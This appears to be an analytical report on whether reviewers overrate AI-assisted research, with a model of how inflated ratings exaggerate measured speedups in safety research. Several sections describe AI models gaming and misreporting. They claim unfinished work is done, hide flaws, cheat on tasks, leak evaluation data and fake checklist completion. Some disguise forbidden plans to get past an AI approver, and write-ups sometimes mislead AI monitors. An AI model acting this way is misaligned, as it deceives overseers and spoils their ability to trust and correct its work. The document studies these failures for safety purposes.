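The AI proposals again looked better than they were likely to perform, but this time the experts noticed before anyone had run an experiment. Reviewers may have become more sceptical since 2024. The comparison was also harder for the AI, because the human ideas came from published papers, written by people who already knew how those ideas had turned out. Several of the models were small, fast versions, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

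Human reviewers may not rate ideas that people develop with AI any higher than ideas developed without it. Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Better Ideas*, collected 70 one-page proposals from student teams, 36 of them written with AI help. Human reviewers gave both kinds almost the same overall scores, while the language model GPT-4.1 scored the AI-assisted ones higher. This is more encouraging for human review than for automatic screening. But the two kinds of proposal addressed the same research question in only one of 20 cases, and nobody carried out the ideas, so the equal scores would still be inflated if the AI-assisted ideas would have worked less well.

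*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a small experiment with 26 pairs of ideas. Each pair contained the version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. In ten pairs, a blind judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite, and access to related literature didn't prevent this. Some of the rewrites may really have been better. But the researchers had revised their versions in response to experiments, and someone reading only the final text can't see what those experiments had ruled out.

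### Letting experiments choose the ideas

If ratings of untested ideas are unreliable, an AI system can test its ideas instead. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built a system in which a language model proposes ideas, writes the code for them and runs the experiments. The results guide the next round, in which some ideas are variants of those that beat the baseline and others must be completely different. The share of variants grows over time.

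They tried this on two problems with Claude 4.5 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The first was to improve how a small model learns mathematical reasoning. Within ten rounds, the best AI method raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the 68.8% that the best student achieved in a Stanford course with the same assignment. The second was to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. The search cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took 2.1 minutes.

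With GPT-5 on the speed problem, a search guided by feedback from experiments clearly beat the best of an equal number of ideas that the model produced without feedback. Claude 4.5 Opus kept finding better ideas over many rounds, but the other two models soon stopped.

Reinforcement learning on the results worked less well. Si and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for ideas that scored well in experiments. Its ideas improved on average, but its best idea didn't, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. That is a drawback for research, where one very good idea can matter more than many decent ones.

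The incentive to look good remains when a measurement replaces a reviewer. Several times during early development on the speed problem, models changed the code in a way that leaked the text to be predicted, which inflated the results. The researchers had to lock the evaluation settings and rewrite the final test to reveal only one piece of text at a time.

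## What preprints and peer review records show

The studies of edited papers and executed ideas each covered only a few dozen cases. Preprint servers, where researchers post papers before peer review, hold millions of papers, and some conferences publish every review. These records show how much more people write with AI and how reviewers respond to that writing, but they rarely show which papers are right.

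### More papers per author

The largest study is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). It analysed 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv (mathematics, physics, computer science and other quantitative fields), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social sciences and law).

Nobody had recorded which authors used AI, so the researchers inferred it from the words in each abstract. They took abstracts from before 2023 as samples of human writing and had GPT-3.5 rewrite them to get samples of AI writing. They counted a later abstract as AI-assisted if its mix of words was close enough to that of the rewritten abstracts. An author counted as an AI adopter from their first AI-assisted preprint onward.

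The researchers then compared the change in adopters' monthly output with the change among similar authors who hadn't adopted AI. They left out the core AI fields, which were growing fast anyway. Relative to the other authors, adopters posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. On bioRxiv, the increase was 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions and 40.0% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. This suggests a good part of the gain came from AI making it easier to write in English.

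Kusumegi and colleagues warn that they can't show that AI caused the increase. An author can be identified as an adopter only by posting a preprint, so a productive period may lead to the detected adoption instead of following from it. People who take up AI early may also differ from those who don't. The detector can't tell which co-author used AI, and almost certainly misses AI text that authors have edited heavily. "AI-assisted" here therefore means that the finished abstract still resembled GPT-3.5's writing.

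Even if AI did cause the increase, it is an increase in the number of papers. A researcher who splits one study into two papers doubles their output by this measure without doing more research.

Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. On October 1, 2026, arXiv limited every submitter to two papers per calendar month. Boboris, who announced the policy for arXiv, calls it a stopgap. Before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and volunteer moderators only had to restrain the few who went well above it.

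arXiv also complains about quality. Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, quotes its references to "thin papers of narrow scope", single studies cut up into several articles, and a marked increase in dense, AI-written papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, blames a relatively small proportion of authors. Earlier in the year arXiv had introduced a one-year suspension for authors who submit unchecked AI output. As CERN Courier (2026) explains, the evidence has to be incontrovertible, such as citations of papers that don't exist or a leftover note from the model about filling in the real numbers. Only careless authors leave evidence like that.

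The limit didn't reduce total submissions in its first month. arXiv received a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October is a day longer than September, though, and the daily rate rose by only about 1%.

Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the pace of science to the time of volunteer moderators, when researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days. Submission counts can't settle this dispute, because they would rise with either more thin papers or a real acceleration of science. The moderators' complaints are better evidence, but they are also expert impressions.

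### Complex prose and publication

Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at how well the papers did. They measured the complexity of the writing with the Flesch Reading Ease score, which depends on the length of sentences and words:

reading ease = 206.8 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

A text with 20 words per sentence and 1.7 syllables per word scores about 43, while one with 25 words per sentence and 1.9 syllables per word scores about 21. The researchers reversed the sign of the score so that a higher number means more complex writing. They measured quality by whether a preprint posted since the start of 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024.

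On all three servers, AI-assisted papers had more complex writing than the rest. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers with no detected AI use, but with a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. This reversal remained after the researchers controlled for field and month, and it also appeared when they measured promotional language instead of complexity. They found it again in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference.

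The reversal is roughly what the signalling argument predicts once impressive prose takes no effort. But it could also reflect differences in how much AI was used. A paper may count as AI-assisted whether AI tidied a few sentences or wrote the whole thing. Papers written entirely by AI probably have longer words, and perhaps less careful research behind them. Complexity would then be a sign of how much of the paper AI wrote, and reviewers might be reacting to weak research, to prose they recognise as AI-written, or to both.

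Either way, the result counts against a strong version of the inflation claim, in which ornate prose is enough to win reviewers over, because the most ornate AI-assisted papers do worst.

Complex prose could still inflate reviewers' ratings of AI-assisted papers, but by too little to offset the papers' lower quality. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each step up in complexity goes with a 1-point drop in the true quality of these papers, and that reviewers add 0.4 points because the prose impresses them. Ratings then fall by 0.6 points per step, which produces the reversal, even though reviewers overrate the most complex papers the most.

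Ruling this out would require a measure of quality that doesn't depend on reviewers. Publication is a peer judgement, so a published paper counts as good in these data even if the reviewers missed its errors. The invented "deception feature" paper, which had a wrong label and a score of 7, would have counted as a success.

Complexity is also only one part of polish, and arguably not the most dangerous. In the experiment by Feld and colleagues, professional editing raised economists' ratings while making the introductions slightly easier to read. An AI tool that writes clear, plain, confident prose could get undeserved credit without raising the complexity score.

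### Reviewers' scores for AI-assisted papers

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, compared reviewers' scores for the two kinds of paper directly. They used a similar word-frequency detector, but on full papers, and flagged a paper if the detector put the AI-written share above 15%. They did the same for the reviews. ICLR provides the best data because it also publishes the reviews of papers it rejects. These are the average scores from ICLR 2024 and 2025, counting only reviews with little or no detected AI text:

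| Score | Papers without detected AI text | AI-assisted papers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | 5.12 | 4.15 |
| Soundness | 2.59 | 2.23 |
| Presentation | 2.61 | 2.30 |
| Reviewer's confidence | 3.66 | 3.85 |

AI-assisted papers scored lower even on presentation, which is surprising if AI makes papers look polished. Reviewers may dislike obvious AI prose, or they may give weak research lower scores in every category.

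The difference came mostly from weak papers. Sharma and colleagues set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a rough measure of its quality and compared the remaining scores. When that score was 3 or less, human reviewers rated AI-assisted papers about a point lower than other papers. When it was 8 or more, the ratings were almost the same, although only 29 papers in that group were AI-assisted.

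Sharma and colleagues interpret this as a penalty on weak AI-assisted papers. That may be right, but a single review measures a paper's quality imprecisely. If AI-assisted papers are worse on average, a low score is less likely to be bad luck for them than for other papers, so part of the missing point may reflect a real difference in quality.

It is also unclear how well the flagged papers represent AI-assisted research. The detector flagged only 3.3% of papers at the latest ICLR conference in the data, while a survey that Sharma and colleagues cite found that 81% of researchers use language models in their work. The papers "without detected AI text" must therefore include many whose authors used AI for code or experiments, or edited its prose. Reviewers gave low scores to papers with conspicuous AI prose, but these data don't show how they scored well-edited AI-assisted work, which is more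 likely to mislead them.

Disclosure doesn't fill this gap yet. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that 64% of submissions to ICLR 2026 included a statement on AI use, but that disclosure is much rarer in journals. In early 2025, roughly 40 journal papers had word statistics that suggested AI use for every one that disclosed it. According to the paper, no known study tests whether such a statement alone changes a human reviewer's rating.

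Reviewers use AI too, and this makes them more lenient. At ICLR, scores in reviews with detected AI text were 0.25 points higher than in other reviews for ordinary papers and 0.63 points higher for AI-assisted ones. The gap was larger for AI-assisted papers mainly because more of them were weak, rather than because of favouritism, and reviewers who used AI were lenient towards weak papers of both kinds. When Sharma and colleagues compared the two kinds of review for the same paper, the gaps were 0.24 and 0.34 points, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.058).

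This kind of leniency can still cause differential inflation. If reviewers overrate weak papers and AI-assisted papers are more often weak, the average AI-assisted paper gets more undeserved credit, even though no reviewer favours AI. Replacing the reviewers with AI would make the problem worse. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or a 7, whatever their quality.

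### AI-written papers that passed peer review

In a few cases, people have looked for errors in a paper after reviewers approved it. The best-known case is a paper by The AI Scientist-v2, a system from the company Sakana AI and its academic partners that proposes ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In *The AI Scientist-v2*, Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025) describe submitting three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025, with the organisers' consent. The workshop received 43 submissions in all, and reviewers knew that some might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

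One of the three passed, with scores of 6, 7 and 6, roughly in the top 45% of submissions. The team then withdrew it, as agreed in advance. The paper reported that a penalty meant to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts, tested on arithmetic expressions, hadn't helped.

When the team checked the paper and its code, they found several faults:

- The training and test data overlapped by about 57%, so the test was a poor measure of how the network handled new expressions.
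- The description of the penalty was misleading. It applied to the network's input embeddings, the numbers that stand for each symbol, but readers could easily think it applied to the hidden states, the network's running memory.
- One caption misinterpreted a graph, and another graph contradicted a claim in the text.
- A reported accuracy of 100% was mainly due to the task being easy, and it fell significantly on harder versions.

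The reviewers made sensible requests for things the paper lacked, such as a better rationale, more types of network and more realistic tasks. Neither of the two reviews that the team published mentions the overlap, which the team found when it examined the code. The reviewer who gave the paper a 7 summarised the method as a penalty on the hidden states, which was the misreading the team worried about, and reported a confidence of 4 out of 5.

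It is less clear that the rating was inflated by much. Even knowing about these faults, the team considered the paper technically sound and a borderline accept for the workshop, a judgment close to the 6.33 it received. They had built the system, so they weren't neutral judges, but they also concluded that none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* that the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the main conference. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this lower bar in the *Nature* version. If each AI paper had had a 70% chance, at most one of the three would have been accepted about 22% of the time, so the result can't show whether the system's papers were worse than the average submission.

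The three papers weren't typical of the system's output either. The team chose three ideas from about forty, ran the system several times on each and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. Picking the best-looking of many drafts favours persuasive ones as well as good ones, as in the selection model, although the team could also inspect the code.

The 2026 paper reports that the system's papers get better as the underlying models improve, but an AI reviewer judged their quality. In a test on ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024, this reviewer accepted 45% of the papers the conference had rejected. The comparable figure for human reviewers in a NeurIPS experiment was 17%.

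In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) gave six research systems the questions behind eight award-winning papers. An automated review process accepted 10 of the 37 resulting papers that were long enough to review. But human experts rated those 10 mostly between reject and borderline reject, and reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews.

These experts knew that AI had written every paper, and their review form included a question about hallucinations (things the AI made up). The workshop reviewers had neither that knowledge nor such a question. The contrast may mean that a warning and a specific question help people find errors, but the papers also differed, and many came from older models such as GPT-4o.

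Evidence about errors in published work is thinner and mostly concerns references. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) cites a GPTZero report of 100 hallucinations in papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. GPTZero sells AI-text detection. NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers, so the reported hallucinations affected at most 2% of them. The problem was much more common at Agents4Science, a conference for papers written by AI. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (2025) estimates that only about 44% of submissions had no hallucinated references.

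Invented references are among the easiest errors to confirm after acceptance, because anyone can look up a reference. Exposing a wrong interpretation of a real experiment takes another experiment, so these counts probably leave out most of the errors that matter for alignment research.

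## What AI safety researchers report from using AI

Unlike peer reviewers, researchers who use AI tools every day have to build on the output, so they run into some of its errors later. Most of their reports are anecdotal, but they come from AI safety work itself, unlike the evidence from edited economics papers or freelance bids. A few groups have also begun to measure the same problems.

### Work that looks further along than it is

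Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the fullest account in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026). He mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often in a setup where one agent plans a large project and hands parts of it to others without supervision. The models often stopped early and said they had finished. They left problems out of their write-ups or mentioned them where few readers would notice, and on very hard tasks they quite often cheated without making this clear.

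In one small project, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a paper on the "reversal curse", the finding that a language model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A". He told the model to work on its own and be thorough, but it often skipped substantial parts of the project without noting this in its output. In his experience, the skipped parts tend to be the harder ones, which a program can't easily check. When he asks a model whether it followed all the instructions, it typically says right away that it didn't, but someone who reviews only the finished write-up usually can't ask.

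Greenblatt also had models build a set of questions that each required several steps of reasoning. The first version was useless because the questions gave away one of the steps. When he asked to see some of the data, the model showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem. When he asked whether there were any issues, it immediately found the flaw.

He claims more broadly that AI models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work is hard to check. If so, rating inflation will grow even while the research improves. But he bases this on his impression of the trend, not on measurements. Testing it would require both ratings and true quality for similar tasks across several generations of models.

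### When another AI reviews the work

Greenblatt used a separate copy of the model as a reviewer and told it to be critical and to distrust existing write-ups. This gave him a reasonable picture in fairly simple cases. In harder ones, the write-ups sometimes convinced the reviewer that a run had achieved something it hadn't. Occasionally this happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred.

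The reviewers' ratings could also be surprisingly poor measures of actual progress, partly because runs that cheated and overstated their results looked better despite achieving less. In the selection model, this is a negative *ρ*, which makes picking the best-rated run less useful.

Carlsmith lost time in one case. Several runs had worked in parallel on a task with a numerical score, and one got a much better score by blatantly cheating. He asked a model to merge the approaches and describe them. A close reader could have spotted the cheating from the description, but the model didn't point it out, so he had it merge the approaches and tune the result. The model acknowledged the cheating as soon as he asked. This was "number go up" work, which he considers the easiest kind to evaluate.

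Greenblatt tried many countermeasures, including a checklist that the model had to complete before it could stop. The model sometimes declared the checklist complete when it wasn't. Measures tailored to specific problems fixed about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, but they made the work slower and more bloated. He also noticed that AI reviewers were somewhat worse at judging a project if the system working on it had already been running its own periodic reviews. That fits the selection argument, though it is only an informal observation.

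### How far this experience generalises

Greenblatt says his use of AI is unusual. He often gives the models tasks at the limit of what they can manage, and he expects far fewer of these problems in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. Some people told him that OpenAI's Codex oversells its work less but is also less competent on vaguely specified tasks. He guesses that training rewarded habits that made work look successful to graders who couldn't check it properly. In many cases, he can't tell whether a problem came from such habits or from a lack of ability. He doesn't think the models are deliberately sabotaging his work.

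In a comment on the post, an employee of an AI company accepted that these problems were more common than they had thought, and said they had probably underestimated their importance. But they argued that today's models lack several worse traits people had feared, such as secretly pursuing long-term goals or strategically covering up mistakes, and that these models generally admit mistakes when asked.

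Another commenter doubted that models usually admit problems when asked. Anthropic had described a case in which Claude Mythos Preview never started part of a task. When the user asked why it was taking so long, the model made up technical details and discouraged further checking. The employee replied that Anthropic's examples came from various versions of the model, not necessarily the final one. If models usually do admit problems, reviewers can quickly check a piece of work before rating it by asking the model that produced it what is wrong with it.

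That check may not last. Wei Dai, who also commented, worries that once developers have trained away the visible bad habits, an AI could be trying its best and still produce flawed solutions to hard alignment problems. If those solutions looked good to the AI as well as to people, the AI would not know of any flaws to admit.

Another user said that Opus 4.6 would break a program, blame the failing test on an older fault, and almost never check whether the test had failed before. A user who wrote papers with Claude complained that it invented terms such as "compilation gaps", which sound right to a newcomer but make no sense to a specialist. Someone who runs a software security company found that when an AI reviewer couldn't find a real vulnerability, it reported things that were true but harmless. So a long list of faults from an AI reviewer isn't necessarily evidence of bad work.

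One commenter pointed out that people in large organisations also hide mistakes and exaggerate their successes, because this helps them get hired and promoted. This is a good objection when comparing AI-assisted research with unassisted research. If people oversell their work as much as AI does, the ratings of both are inflated and the comparison may be fair. Greenblatt clearly thinks they don't, since he would call a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but neither he nor the commenter has measured the difference.

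### Whether the problem is shrinking

In April 2026, Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost completely gone. His estimates were for tasks as hard for the new models as his tasks were for the old ones. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and programs can't check the answer.

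Anthropic released Opus 4.7 within days of the post, and one commenter found it better on several of these points, particularly at finishing the whole task.

Tests on impossible tasks are less encouraging. According to Greenblatt, Mythos Preview cheated on about 20% of them even when clearly told not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. Bowkis and colleagues cite 45% for Opus 4.7, but the two figures may not be comparable because, in Greenblatt's experience, explicit instructions reduce cheating. Neither figure estimates how often research reports contain false claims, because most research tasks, unlike impossible ones, offer an honest way to succeed.

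### Research tasks graded by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own work. The October round gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Graders used a rubric listing what they would expect from an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the rubric's items on average. It adds that Epoch would have rejected every one of these outputs or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it.

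One error closely resembles the invented "deception feature". GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do, although its own limit had caused them. A reader who saw only the result would have to think to ask about the limit to catch the error.

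The next round included newer models, but again none met the standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%, though they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings.

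The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason not to let an AI choose which papers a human reviewer sees. Sharma and colleagues found little sign of such favouritism in AI-assisted conference reviews, but people were at least partly involved in those reviews.

Epoch's graders do the tasks for a living and use a detailed rubric that makes them look for specific faults, so their scores are probably less inflated than a typical reviewer's. But measuring the inflation would take a second set of scores, from people who hadn't found the faults. Also, most of Epoch's work isn't alignment research.

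### Outside experts and company evidence

Missing information can affect how experts judge a company's safety claims, as well as individual papers. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, but they didn't think the report came close to ruling out misalignment.

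The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Experts who read only the public version would probably have rated the monitoring too highly, even if they read it carefully.

Access to more internal evidence doesn't remove all uncertainty. METR saw much more of this evidence for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of it from the published version. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain about what it meant.

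### Alignment methods scored by benchmarks

The best evidence that AI can do useful safety research comes from a study that didn't rely on expert ratings. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). All ten already have public benchmarks.

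For each behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, each trying to improve a small open model. An agent would study earlier work, propose a method and write a short paper about it. It then trained the model for about half an hour and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents shared their results, so they could build on one another's attempts.

The evaluator measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved on three to five benchmarks:

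share closed = (score after training − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The evaluator took the geometric mean of the share closed on each benchmark, so a method scored zero overall if its score on a single benchmark did not improve. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

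The agents never saw the test questions, and they weren't told about a further benchmark for each behaviour. On that held-out benchmark, the top-scoring method beat the original model for all ten behaviours. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. They usually did better in open-ended audits too, in which another AI invents new scenarios to provoke the behaviour. The score came from the trained model, so a persuasive write-up can't explain these gains.

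For comparison, 28 people had up to eight hours to propose ideas, and they came up with 30 covering seven of the behaviours. Each person had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. The team implemented these ideas and scored them in the same way. The best AI method beat the best human idea for all seven behaviours, and overtook it after 6.4 hours on average. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a human idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

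Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest between the agents and the human researchers, for good reasons. The human researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas. For three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, and a few rounds of testing might have changed that. The agents also had roughly 150 scored attempts per behaviour, compared with about four human ideas. Even if all the methods were equally good and the scores differed only by normally distributed noise, the best of 150 would score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about 1.0.

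The study does show that agents can search through many methods cheaply. Running the model cost about $4 an hour per agent, while the human researchers received $150 an hour.

In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best resulting model scored 65% in the audits. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

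### What the benchmarks leave out

The capability check used so few test questions that a method could pass unless a score fell by more than about 11 to 13 points. The selected methods lowered the score for following instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The team acknowledges that the check rules out a collapse in capability but doesn't show that capability is unchanged. A safety gain might therefore have come with a real loss of usefulness.

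Language models graded the free-form answers on some benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both ran and judged the audits in the main experiments. A trained model could in principle learn to write answers that AI judges rate highly, although the variety of tests makes this harder. The team didn't test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

A monitor flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent reran the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the AI that approved proposals, which is persuasive writing aimed at a reviewer. Only one of the 39 methods, a lucky rerun, reached the top three for its behaviour, and none became a reported result.

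This rate is much lower than Greenblatt saw on some very hard tasks without clean automatic scoring, where the models cheated well over half the time. The gap may reflect the newer model, the stricter setup or the easier scoring. The monitor was also Opus 4.8, so it may have missed cheating that it found convincing.

Complexity and novelty, which might impress a reviewer, were poor predictors of what worked. Methods became more complex and scored higher over each run, but among methods from the same stage, the link between complexity and score weakened or reversed. When the team accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. In the audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

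The larger limitation is that the chosen problem already had a definition of deception and a test for it, whereas much of alignment research is working out what to test. Chen and colleagues say their results may not carry over to the hard-to-supervise tasks that concern Bowkis and colleagues.

### The missing comparison

None of this work compares expert ratings of AI-assisted safety research with later ground truth. Greenblatt describes his first impressions and what he later found, but didn't score either. Epoch has only the expert grades, and Chen and colleagues have only the outcomes. The execution study by Si and colleagues comes closest, but few of its projects were about safety.

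Chen and colleagues already have much of the material for such a comparison. Their agents had to finish each short paper before seeing any results and couldn't change it afterwards. Safety researchers could rate a sample of these papers alongside the human proposals, and someone could then compare the ratings with the held-out scores. There would be differential inflation if the AI methods scored worse than human methods with the same rating.

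Another approach is to hide part of a published safety paper and see whether a model can complete the experiments, as in *can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a 2026 project on the forum LessWrong. Researchers can then check the model's work against the original paper, but the model may remember that paper. To detect this, the project asked models whether they recognised each paper. One researcher objected that Claude Fable could recall details of his paper, including a quirk in how the model he had studied wrote code during evaluations.

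Conceptual research may remain hard to judge even years later. A commenter on Greenblatt's post pointed out that a strategy memo becomes much easier to judge after six months, once its predictions have come true or failed. However, experts may still disagree about an alignment research agenda after two years.

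## How inflated ratings enlarge the measured speedup

We don't know how large the inflation is in this field because there is no data on how highly rated safety research later turned out. But we can work out how a given amount of inflation would change an estimate of speedup, and how a study could measure and remove the inflation.

### From ratings to a speedup

Suppose a team finishes *N* pieces of research in a fixed number of hours. Their average true quality is *q*, and reviewers rate them too highly by a factor of (1 + *b*), so a *b* of 0.2 means that ratings are 20% too high. If the amount of research is *N* × *q*, then

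true speedup = (*N* × *q* with AI) / (*N* × *q* without AI)

Someone who has only the ratings uses *q* × (1 + *b*) instead of *q*, which gives

measured speedup = true speedup × (1 + *b* with AI) / (1 + *b* without AI)

The last fraction is a distortion factor. It equals 1 if reviewers overrate both kinds of work by the same percentage, however large that percentage is. It doesn't depend on *N*, so a team that produces ten times as many papers with AI has the same distortion factor as one that produces no more than before.

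Adding the same number of points to every paper's rating changes the ratio, and it overstates the speedup if the AI-assisted papers are worse on average.

The study of executed ideas by Si and colleagues gives a rough sense of how large the distortion factor could be. The AI ideas' average overall score was 1.17 times that of the human ideas before execution (5.38/4.60) and 0.86 times after it (3.41/3.97), which gives a distortion factor of about 1.36 (1.17/0.86). If the same factor applied to a team whose true speedup was 1.5, the measured speedup would be about 2.0.

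This number shouldn't be taken too seriously, because a ratio only makes sense on a scale with a meaningful zero. The review form runs from 1 to 10, so the worst possible project still counts as one unit of research. Counting from 1 instead of 0 raises the factor to about 1.50. The choice matters for the other scores too:

| Score | Distortion factor, counting from 0 | Distortion factor, counting from 1 |
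|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 1.22 | 1.28 |
| Excitement | 1.48 | 1.64 |
| Effectiveness | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| Overall | 1.36 | 1.50 |

The AI ideas that people executed also happened to have unusually high ideation scores. Replacing the overall ideation scores with the averages for all the human ideas and all the model-ranked AI ideas lowers the factor from 1.36 to 1.20. Using the hand-picked AI ideas instead of the model-ranked ones gives 1.32. These figures all describe ideas from a 2024 model that worked alone, whereas most AI-assisted research today mixes human and AI work.

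### Counting accepted papers

Counting sound papers avoids the problem with the scale because a count has a true zero. In this invented example, a team works for the same number of hours with and without AI. Reviewers accept 90% of sound work, whether or not it was AI-assisted. They also accept 20% of unsound work done without AI and 45% of unsound work done with it.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
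| Papers written | 10 | 20 |
| Sound papers | 4 | 6 |
| Unsound papers | 6 | 14 |
| Sound papers accepted | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| Unsound papers accepted | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| All papers accepted | 4.8 | 11.7 |

The true speedup is 6/4, or 1.5. The measured speedup is 11.7/4.8, or 2.44. More than half of the accepted AI-assisted papers are unsound, compared with a quarter of the others.

Much of this comes from the higher false pass rate, but some would remain without it. If reviewers accepted only 20% of unsound papers from each source, they would accept 8.2 of the AI-assisted papers, and the measured speedup would still be 1.71. The team submits more unsound papers for each sound one when it uses AI, so even reviewers who are equally careful with both kinds of work accept a larger proportion of unsound papers among the AI-assisted ones they pass.

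Both causes appear in the general formula. Let *t* be the share of sound papers that reviewers accept, *f* the false pass rate, and *u* the number of unsound papers for each sound one. Then

measured speedup = true speedup × (*t* + *uf* with AI) / (*t* + *uf* without AI)

In the example, *u* is 1.5 without AI and 2.33 with it. When *u* is large, as it may be on hard conceptual problems, many of the accepted papers can be unsound even if the false pass rate is low. For example, if there are 20 unsound attempts for each sound one and the false pass rate is 5%, reviewers accept more unsound papers than sound ones.

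The measured speedup could be large even if the AI tool doesn't help at all. Suppose the team still writes 20 papers with AI, but only 4 are sound, as many as before. At a false pass rate of 45%, reviewers accept 10.8 papers, so the measured speedup is 2.25 although the true speedup is 1.

These calculations also leave out the time spent on review. Each finished project in the study by Si and colleagues was reviewed by four or five people who spent nearly an hour each, or about four hours in total. If the invented team spent 400 hours on research and each paper took another four hours to review, the total would be 440 hours without AI and 480 with it. The true speedup would fall from 1.5 to about 1.4. Other researchers would also lose time if they built on the unsound papers that passed review.

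### Why the error matters more for safety

A company may use speedup estimates to decide whether its safety research is keeping up with its capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) list this question as one of the main uncertainties about using AI to develop AI. They say it is unclear whether productivity gains differ between safety teams and other teams, and how often human reviewers miss errors introduced by AI. The invented example shows why a company needs to know both.

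Suppose AI speeds up the company's capabilities research by a factor of 2.0 and its safety research by only 1.5, so safety research is falling behind. The company scores capabilities research on benchmarks, which correctly show 2.0, but it scores safety research by counting the papers that reviewers accept, and gets 2.44. Safety research then appears to be gaining more from AI, so the company may feel comfortable using AI to speed up everything.

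Capabilities research will probably speed up before safety research, because it usually has clearer measures of success and more of it is engineering, which AI tools do well. Chan and colleagues also suggest that safety research may be harder to accelerate because safety is harder to measure.

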